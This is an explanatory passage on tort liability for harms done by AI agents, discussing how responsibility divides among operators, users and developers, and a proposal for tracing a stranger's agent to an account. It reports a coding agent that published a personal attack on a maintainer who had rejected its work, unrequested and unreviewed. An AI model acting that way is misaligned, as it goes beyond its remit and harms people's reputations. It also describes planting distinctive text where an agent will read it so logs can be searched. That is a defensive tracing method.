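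But who added an element is a poor guide to responsibility when a principal leaves a gap carelessly. Yao discusses a coding agent that reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The operator had given it broad freedom to contribute code and write blog posts, with minimal prompts, and neither asked for the attack nor reviewed the post. Even so, someone who lets an agent publish under such loose instructions takes an obvious risk with other people's reputations. Yao would base the operator's liability on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs.

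A specific request does not always clear the developer of liability. If a user tells an agent to publish a false accusation of theft against a rival shop, the user specified the accusation and is the obvious defendant. But Yao cites a rule of US tort law under which a person who knowingly gives substantial help to someone else's wrongdoing can also be liable. A developer will seldom know about a single request, but it might be knowingly helping if it keeps supplying the service to a user who has drawn repeated complaints.

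A strict rule that people answer only for what they specified would also create bad incentives. Users could reduce their liability by giving vaguer instructions, since the agent would then fill in more of the result. Developers could reduce theirs by asking users to approve every choice, since approved choices would formally count as specified. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed defects while feeling confident, so many of those approvals would be little evidence that the content was sound.

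Knowing the source of a mistaken detail is more useful for dividing a loss among defendants than for deciding whether the victim is compensated. A customer who bought the same product twice has lost the same amount whether the cause was a note, a default or a vague request. Tort law can hold several parties liable to the victim and let them settle their shares afterward. A court could then use the log to weigh the user's old note against the missing confirmation step. Since the toolmaker usually controls the log, Yao suggests letting courts hold missing or selective records against whoever was responsible for keeping them.

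Some victims will have trouble finding anyone to sue. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that a person harmed by a stranger's agent can see what it did but not whose account it ran on. The company hosting the model has records linked to accounts, but no easy way to tell which session caused the harm. They propose that an authorized body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, place distinctive text where the agent will read it and then ask the company to search its logs for that text. This works only if the agent is still active and uses a model hosted by a company that keeps such logs.
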